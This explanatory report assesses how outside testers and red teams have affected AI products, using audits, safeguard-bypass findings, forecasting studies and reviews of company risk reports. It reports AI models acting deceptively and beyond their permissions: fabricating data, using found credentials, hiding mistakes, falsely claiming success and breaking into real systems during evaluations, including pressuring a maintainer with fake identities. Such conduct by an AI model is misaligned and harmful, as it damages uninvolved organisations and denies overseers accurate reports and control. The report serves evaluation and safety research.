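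The best-known study along these lines predates the spread of generative AI. In 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The researchers used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers told the companies and published the results in early 2018, naming the companies.

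Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not measured | 31.4% |
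| Kairos | not measured | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not cover, did about as badly in 2018 as those three had in 2017. This fits the idea that public criticism by outsiders led the three companies to make repairs they would otherwise have made later or not at all.

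The study cannot settle how much the test added, because the researchers measured Amazon and Kairos only at the follow-up. Amazon's product might have improved by ten points over the same period or not at all, so nobody can subtract its progress from Microsoft's. The companies also differed in size and in how much they cared about this product. The three that improved knew which test they had failed, so they may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on the photographs their customers use. The study's design is still stronger than any in the published record on generative AI. Knovel Engineering's before-and-after tests in Singapore, for example, had no comparison group.

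A scheme such as Singapore's sandbox could give every product that enters a short baseline test, then randomly choose which products get a full outside test immediately and which get it six months later. At six months, it could retest them all with new questions, using the products still waiting as the comparison group. One difficulty is that the scheme had covered only 30 applications by mid-2026. Another is that a colonoscopy summariser and a property chatbot have no error rate in common. The share of baseline faults still present after six months might work as a measure for both products.

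### Checking forecasts against what happened

A test result is partly a forecast of how a model will behave after release. If a model seldom deceives users in testing, people will expect the same in use, and they may be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between results before release and behaviour in use. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

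*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI systematically checked some of its forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave after release. The researchers took conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

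For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

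For GPT-5.4, the method did about as well overall as a forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, because many rates hardly changed. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product. They also note that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

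This work was all in-house, so it shows how well a company can predict its own product's behaviour, not what an outsider would add. But the researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data, and were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. An outsider without the company's records could therefore make forecasts that are rough but better than chance.

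One way to measure what an outside test adds is to compare forecasts. Before a release, the company and the outsider would each write down how often they expect problems to occur in real use, and a few months later a neutral party would compare both forecasts with the actual rates. If the outsider's forecast was closer, or if the two forecasts combined were more accurate than the company's alone, the gain in accuracy is what the outsider added. The comparison needs figures from real use that only the company has.

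Forecasts of accidents are harder to score, because a company may prevent the accident by acting on the warning. If an outsider warns that customers will be able to see one another's data and the company repairs the fault, the leak never happens, and a researcher who only compared warnings with later incidents would count a false alarm. Warnings come true only when the company ignores them or fails to repair the fault. To score forecasts fairly, researchers have to record whether the company acted on each warning, then compare incidents among the unrepaired faults with incidents that nobody had predicted. There are also few serious accidents, and companies do not report them all.

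### The study that is missing

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much outside testing improves generative AI products compared with what their companies would have done anyway. The closest study covers a different kind of system. Longpre and colleagues cite an outside audit by Behzad and others (2026) of how LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters ranks people of different races and sexes. The audit produced insights that complemented LinkedIn's in-house evaluations, which suggests that the outsiders saw something new. But this doesn't establish that LinkedIn would have missed the problems they found, or that it then fixed them.

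One way to estimate what outside tests add is to ask experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, which put audits among the most popular measures. They were judging audits that were legally required, done well and overseen by competent regulators, and few audits today meet that description. Only about 8% of respondents worked in industry, where people are more likely to know what in-house teams find on their own. The survey is good evidence that specialists expect outside tests to help, but it gives little indication of how much.

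The cheapest way to improve the measurement is for the company commissioning the test to write down, before it starts, every fault it already knows about and the date it expects to repair each one. It can then give the sealed list to someone outside the project. Comparing the list with the tester's report shows which faults were new, and comparing the expected repair dates with the actual ones shows how much sooner the others were repaired. Without such a record, a company can easily persuade itself later that it knew about a fault all along.

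## What outside tests have found, missed and caused

Without controlled studies, most of the evidence about outside testing comes from individual cases. Public documents on six of them show who did the testing, what the company changed and sometimes whether its own staff already knew of the problem. Developers invited the testers in five cases. In the sixth, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested a talking teddy bear on its own initiative.

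| Product | Outside tester | Did the company already know? | Did an outsider test the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's security | CAISI | No, according to OpenAI | OpenAI mentions no retest |
| ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Yes, over several rounds |
| Anthropic's filters for Claude | CAISI and the UK institute | Not stated | Probably, since Anthropic kept giving them newer versions |
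| An early version of Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research | Largely yes, according to Anthropic | Not with the same tests |
| GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | The institute could not, but other outsiders tested the launch version |
| Kumma, a teddy bear | PIRG | Not stated | The toymaker did its own audit |

### Finds by the American and British institutes

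The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent are the best example of outside testers finding something the company didn't know about. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's experts had early access to the product, which helped them learn how it worked, and they attacked it again after release. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, and a tester with less time might have reported them as harmless. After more analysis, they built a complete attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the session and posed as the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI writes that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

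The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute unfinished versions of the protections, a model with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine one part at a time. The two teams met about once a week. After the institute attacked the protections, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked them again.

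This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforces its rules, and others to train its filters further. According to OpenAI, the institute judged the protections substantially stronger by the end. Finding a general way around them took sophisticated methods, and trying would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and eventually ban the account.

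OpenAI says some of these weaknesses would have been much harder for real attackers to find, because they would not have had the institute's access. A dozen reports therefore makes the public products look more exposed than they were. OpenAI's other work on its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. The institute may have found faults that those campaigns missed, but OpenAI does not say how many faults both found, so readers can't tell how many only the institute found.

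Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, describes similar work. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to misuse Claude, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them. It redesigned the filters in response to one attack, because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks. The institutes found another general attack so recently that Anthropic was still using it to improve the filters when it published the post.

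Anthropic gave the testers models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, details of the filters' design, and a record of known weaknesses. Because the testers had that record, the weaknesses the institutes found were probably new to the company, although Anthropic does not say so for each one.

Nearly all these details come from the two companies. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, names no flaw and refers readers to the companies' posts, as does AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The two agencies endorsed the companies' accounts in general terms, so these details are unlikely to be invented, but readers cannot tell whether the companies left out flaws they had not fixed.

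The British institute, AISI, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found weaknesses in every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months apart. Safeguards can evidently become much harder to beat in a short time, but the figure does not separate the effect of outside testing from that of the developers' own work.

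When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, it found a general way around the protections against cyber misuse after six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. The method worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the protections several times, but the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final protections worked.

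OpenAI bases its assurance about the launch version on its campaigns with other outside red teamers, and that assurance does not expressly cover the institute's attack. In 2025 the institute retested the protections after each round of repairs and could say that they had improved, but in 2026 it could report only that they had failed before the repair.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for blind spots in its own assessment of Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025. Apollo tested an early snapshot from partway through training. It gave the model instructions that invited strategic reasoning and watched for sabotage and deception. Most of the instructions told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

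According to Apollo's summary, reprinted in Anthropic's system card, the snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally.

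Anthropic writes that the findings "largely mirrored" what its staff had already seen. It attributed most of the behaviour to early versions' general tendency to obey harmful instructions too readily, even a request to plan a terrorist attack. Staff had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. After they restored it and made several other changes, Anthropic judged the released model about as cautious as its predecessors.

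If Anthropic's account is right, Apollo's test added little under the strict definition, because the staff already knew of the fault and were likely to fix it. But Apollo had tested other companies' models with similar methods, so it could show that the snapshot was unusual and not just imperfect. Its advice also gave readers of the system card a blunter judgement than Anthropic might have given.

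The repair is harder to assess. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios it ran in-house, it believes the model now behaves roughly like others on the market. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to hire Apollo again for the final version, but added that companies that admit no risks at all are far worse. Rerunning Apollo's tests on the final model would have been the obvious way to show that the behaviour had gone, as long as the model did not simply recognise the scenarios.

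### The talking teddy bear

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group PIRG's yearly toy safety survey, researchers with no more access than a customer talked to several toys that contain chatbots (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Combs (2025) counts four toys, while Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* counts three. The worst was Kumma, a plush bear made by the Singaporean company FoloToy. It explained how to light a match, and in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes it discussed sexual topics in depth. The bear might have passed a test made up of single questions, as might the City Developments chatbot, which disclosed forbidden data only after several legitimate questions.

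FoloToy and OpenAI responded quickly to PIRG's test. FoloToy withdrew Kumma and its other AI toys and began an internal safety audit, its chief executive told CNN (*Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*). OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). If either company already knew about the problem, it had not stopped the sales. So the test probably added a lot, although it covered only a few toys and cost the manufacturer nothing.

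There is less evidence that FoloToy fixed the bear. The company put it back on sale after a one-week review, according to Fox News, and AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* found it for sale again. Combs reports that PIRG said FoloToy had changed the toy after its audit, but that PIRG remained worried about the rest of the industry. In December, two US senators wrote to six toymakers, including FoloToy, to ask what safeguards they had, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). A bad result in one outside test had led to questions for other toymakers, which a confidential test for FoloToy could not have done.

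### Misbehaviour that outside tests did not prevent

Outsiders test every major OpenAI model before release, yet the company has published a growing list of incidents in which its models did things nobody had asked for. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes six that the company disclosed in September 2026. One model, while answering a routine question about earnings in a California county, found a password-like access key exposed online and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source. Another model had worked out the right answer to a question about lakes but had been asked to cite a web page, so it uploaded its own file to the internet without asking the user and planned to cite that.

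Four of the six incidents involved models that were in training or that OpenAI had not released. In one, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, still in training, added instructions for hiding mistakes from the user to their working notes. Outside testers who receive a nearly finished model about a week before launch cannot catch such behaviour when it first appears.

In April, the outside tester Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. The model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI published the result in the GPT-5.5 system card. In July, OpenAI found the next model writing notes to conceal mistakes. This was a different fault in a different model, but the two problems are related, which suggests that Apollo's warning did not lead to a lasting fix.

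The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows a different gap, in that pre-release tests would not have covered the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the AI agents involved were taking part in an in-house cybersecurity evaluation, and that most of the activity came from a research model used only internally. OpenAI had never planned to release that model (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

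Outside testers had already studied whether agents could escape. In March 2026, Britain's AISI published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, according to its list of publications. But a test of whether a model can escape gives little idea of whether it will try when nobody has asked it to. OpenAI had better evidence on that point. The company said in September that it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before the incident, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Its staff had noticed the problem, but the response was not strong enough.

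### Harm that testing caused

Outside tests can also cause damage. To measure a model's hacking skills, testers often switch off its safeguards and give it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to break into a simulated network and find hidden text. In the summer of 2026, several such exercises extended beyond the simulation into real systems.

Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. All six involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI companies. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding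 between the two companies had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the invented target, attacked the real company instead, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real.

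The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had reviewed the records closely enough, and the two victims Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. Irregular's open connection also affected OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, again because an invented target had the same name as the site.

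The British institute left its agents' internet connection open on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted them to work under conditions like those of a human attacker, who can download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity started, and contained it within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

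By these figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. The comparison is weak evidence about the two models because the runs were not independent: later agents found and reused accounts and messages that earlier ones had left online. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

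OpenAI's own staff also lost control, in the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had hacked real systems in tests before release. But hiring an outside tester means a second organisation has to set up a secure environment, and the misunderstanding with Irregular arose between two such organisations.

### What the companies and testers changed

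Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. Before resuming them, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company built a program that monitors tests as they run, blocks attempts to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk in-house tests to stronger isolation. Its security drive, which began in April and involved reassigning about 150 product engineers, had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

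Outside organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the model in an isolated environment without internet access unless the test requires it, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for ways outside the rules.
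- State the limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" still holds if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the game.
- Monitor the model's reasoning and actions during the run, and stop it when it goes out of bounds.

The British institute is adding live monitoring and finer controls on network access, and will require testers to justify each request for internet access. In October it published an update on these changes and the work still to do. OpenAI's statement of 4 August mostly set out intentions, promising to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and when testers must report an incident. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began writing a guide to running such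 tests securely.

Tighter rules make accidents less likely, but they may make tests less realistic. An agent without internet access cannot download tools as a real attacker would, so its score may understate the danger. Anthropic still allows internet access in some tests of unreleased models, if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits.

The companies also learned about their models from the incidents. In July, Anthropic called its three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later it also listed two alignment faults: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The British institute had never seen models act so clearly with autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting. Testers would have learned this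 with less trouble, and without affecting outsiders, in a properly sealed environment.

### Gaps in the published record

All but one of the problems described here come with a fix or a promise of one, unlike most of those in the Belfer Center's count. Companies choose which collaborations to describe, and they have an incentive to pick those that went well. In most cases, the company that made the fix is also the only source for how quickly or how well it worked.

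Selection affects the incident record as well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that METR gathered from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more cases because it described more of what it saw, rather than because its models misbehave more often. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warned that its own reports shouldn't be taken to show how often misalignment occurs, and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too rare.

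Company disclosures could also be slow. On 25 May, OpenAI discovered three of the incidents that it published nearly four months later, in mid-September, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In October it disclosed four more, two of which it rated critical. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that it discovered and disclosed those two only months after they happened. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also later admitted that the summer's incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

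Some cases became public only because outsiders investigated. In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that it had considered this similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued in Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that American transparency laws would not have covered such events.

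## How outside findings become in-house tests and standards

A company can turn an outside tester's finding into a test that its own staff run on every new version, to catch the fault if it returns after being fixed. Outsiders can also review a company's existing tests, and testers can combine what they learn from many products into a shared standard.

### From one prompt to a repeatable test

Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI turns the results of outside red teaming into automated tests:

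1. The tester records the prompt and the model's output, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating.
2. OpenAI's staff decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.
3. The tester's prompts become seeds, from which a language model writes many more.
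4. A classifier, a program that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, scores the model's responses.
5. Staff rerun the test on later versions to see, for example, whether the model still refuses what it should refuse.

OpenAI worked this way on DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. Open-ended red teaming had exposed gaps in the defences against misleading images, sexually explicit content and pictures of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write new prompts modelled on the testers' own. In DALL-E 3, a language model turns the user's request into the text that the image generator receives. GPT-4 also served as the classifier, checking whether this language model refused forbidden requests or rewrote them enough to make them harmless. Because the test covered the text and not the picture, it could miss an innocent-looking description that leads to a forbidden picture,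 like the "visual synonyms" that got past an earlier DALL-E.

The voice imitation that testers found in GPT-4o in 2024 was harder to classify. OpenAI made it a rule that the assistant should always speak in its preset voice. A program can check this by comparing the output with the preset voice, without knowing whose voice the model has copied. If OpenAI had treated imitation purely as a fraud risk, staff would have had to judge which imitations were dangerous. The testers' recordings helped OpenAI build the test and the protections. Because the testers had many different voices and accents, the recordings also helped it check how well GPT-4o worked for different speakers.

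Some findings that lead to new tests reveal capabilities rather than faults. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write text in encodings such as Base64, and OpenAI then tested whether one model could encrypt a message that another could decrypt.

In November 2025, OpenAI still described red teaming as a source of data for building evaluations. In 2026, accidental break-ins during outside tests by Irregular led Anthropic to require some outside testers to have the model try to escape the test environment under supervision before the main test.

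Outside findings can fail to become in-house tests. OpenAI built tests for only some of the areas where DALL-E 3 had gaps. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable, and the company settles the disagreement. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot flatters lonely users until they stop calling their friends. If the company's policies cover only violence, sex, fraud and self-harm, and nobody writes a new one, this behaviour breaks no rule. The company won't use the example to create test prompts, and its later scores won't show whether the problem has grown.

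The classifier also makes mistakes, which matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule on 20 of 2,000 prompts, and the classifier catches 90% of real violations but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. It would flag 18 real violations and about 40 acceptable answers, or 58 in all. If the next version breaks the rule half as often, the classifier would flag 9 real violations and about 40 acceptable answers, or 49 in all. Violations would have halved, but the number of flagged answers would have fallen by only about 15%. Staff would have to read the flagged answers to see how much better the new version is.

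### How the tests wear out

A test stops being useful when every model passes it. OpenAI no longer reports results on high-school-level hacking challenges because they are too easy to indicate much about risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the company retired several older cybersecurity tests because they added little to its main test. Even on the main test, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version. It solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish, so that version can still measure progress.

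A test also loses value if the model has trained on its questions. OpenAI trained a special version of its gpt-oss model on college-level hacking challenges, and left that version out of its chart of results on those challenges. The same problem arises when staff use red teamers' prompts both to repair a model and to check the repair. Suppose testers found ten kinds of attack, and staff used another language model to write 200 variants of each. If staff train on a random half of the 2,000 prompts and test on the rest, the model will have trained on all ten kinds, and a good score shows only that it learned to handle them. If they keep three kinds out of training, the score on those 600 prompts gives some idea of how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

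Even without such overlap, a collection of past failures does not predict well how a new model will behave in use, as OpenAI found when it checked its forecasts against real conversations. Testing against the collection can still show when an old fault has come back.

Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model of that name does so much more often than its predecessors, but found mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. If it does, a model may pass an old red-team test because it recognises the kind of question.

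### Reviewing the method of the gpt-oss tests

Three outside parties, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, reviewed OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and records from a trial run on another model, o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. These are the main ones it adopted, and the three urgent ones it refused:

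| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check whether ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, is reliable | Adopted: it reran the models on a corrected version and wrote a new test of the same skill |
| Train gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA | Adopted: it had its o3 model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them |
| Show how scores change with more attempts | Adopted: it published plots, and in biology extra attempts did not help |
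| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Adopted: it reported results before and after removing the trained refusals |
| State what resources the imagined attacker has | Adopted: it described a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch |
| Use the best of several attempts in every test | Refused: it had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain |
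| Drop ProtocolQA from the danger criteria, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | Refused: it measured something that no other test did |
| Compare open and closed models with refusals scored as zero | Refused: closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would show little |

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. METR (2025) points out that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests. It still fell short on ProtocolQA, so dropping that test would have removed the main sign that models like o3 were below High. Keeping a flawed version would have made the rating depend on a bad test.

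The new test, TroubleshootingBench, is a lasting product of the review. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, and wrote three questions about what had gone wrong in each. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve other experts who took the test, and no model reached it.

Outsiders also helped create the other four biology tests in the model card. SecureBio supplied the virology questions, the research organisation FutureHouse wrote the original ProtocolQA, and OpenAI designed two tests with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. So outsiders shape in-house testing before any review starts. Later agreement between the company and an outside tester is also less informative, because both may be using the same questions.

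METR alone made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is probably the recommendation to set clear criteria for a High rating, which OpenAI lists as done and METR lists as only partly addressed. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI followed them when it rated gpt-oss.

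OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Their advice had to concern how to draw out dangerous abilities or what else to test, and staff had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards. METR still suggested a safeguard, but OpenAI did not adopt it. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model, or what might happen if a well-funded biology company retrained gpt-oss for its own purposes and published the result.

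The review improved the evidence, but there is no sign that it changed OpenAI's decision about releasing gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained model still performed below o3 overall and fell short of the experts at debugging procedures, and OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

Readers can see only part of what the review added. The model card explains why OpenAI refused the three urgent recommendations but does not list the other eight that OpenAI did not act on. METR originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper, but OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers drafts confidential.

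### METR's two reviews of Anthropic's report

In 2026, METR published its review of part of an Anthropic risk report in two versions, so readers can compare them. In that part, Anthropic argues that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development is very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

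METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered both an original review of the report as it stood and an updated one that allowed for the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains the differences in an appendix. The original raised nine problems, and the updated review dropped two:

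| Problem | Severity | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| The summary counted one person who never directly answered the key question as a "no" | Significant | Dropped |
| The report left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements | Minor | Dropped |
| The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50% chance" | Significant | Kept |
| Staff may be poor judges of how much AI can do in their work | Significant | Kept |
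| The report assumes, without an argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research | Significant | Kept |
| AI could greatly speed up its own development before automating all of it | Significant | Kept |
| Staff whose answers implied a higher risk received follow-up messages | Minor | Kept |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Kept |
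| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Kept |

Anthropic could fix the two dropped problems by rewording its report. It had written that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but five people had first given a different answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four said the chance was below 50%, and the fifth never directly answered the question. The correction makes the report more accurate but doesn't improve the evidence about the model.

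The remaining problems need a better argument or a better survey. If all 16 employees had chosen the lowest option, each could still have meant anything from 0% to 49%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", asking more people, using neutral wording and tracking other signs of faster research, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms. The review could improve Anthropic's in-house testing if later surveys follow this advice. Staff may also write the next questionnaire more carefully if they expect outsiders to read it. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may invest in stronger safeguards earlier if they expect an independent review.

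METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. A reader who looked only at the conclusion would have missed that METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

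METR recommends that readers use the original review. It said it would publish another if Anthropic's revised report differed in important ways. METR (2026) had also reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March. Publishing both versions is an easy way to show what an outside review changed.

Anthropic does not have to commission an outside review every time. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

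### What Google reports about gaps in its tests

In *Imagen 3* (2024), a report on its image generator, Google says that outside testers' findings help "identify gaps in our existing internal evaluation methodologies and policies". The testers chose their own methods and gave Google their prompts and the model's responses as well as their conclusions, so Google had the material it would need to build repeatable tests. But in that statement Google does not name any gap or say what it changed.

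In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it checked whether the outside tests had revealed any deficiencies in its risk assessment and concluded that they "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". The outside results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also agreed with Google's own. For example, the testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels, which Google considered consistent with its in-house findings.

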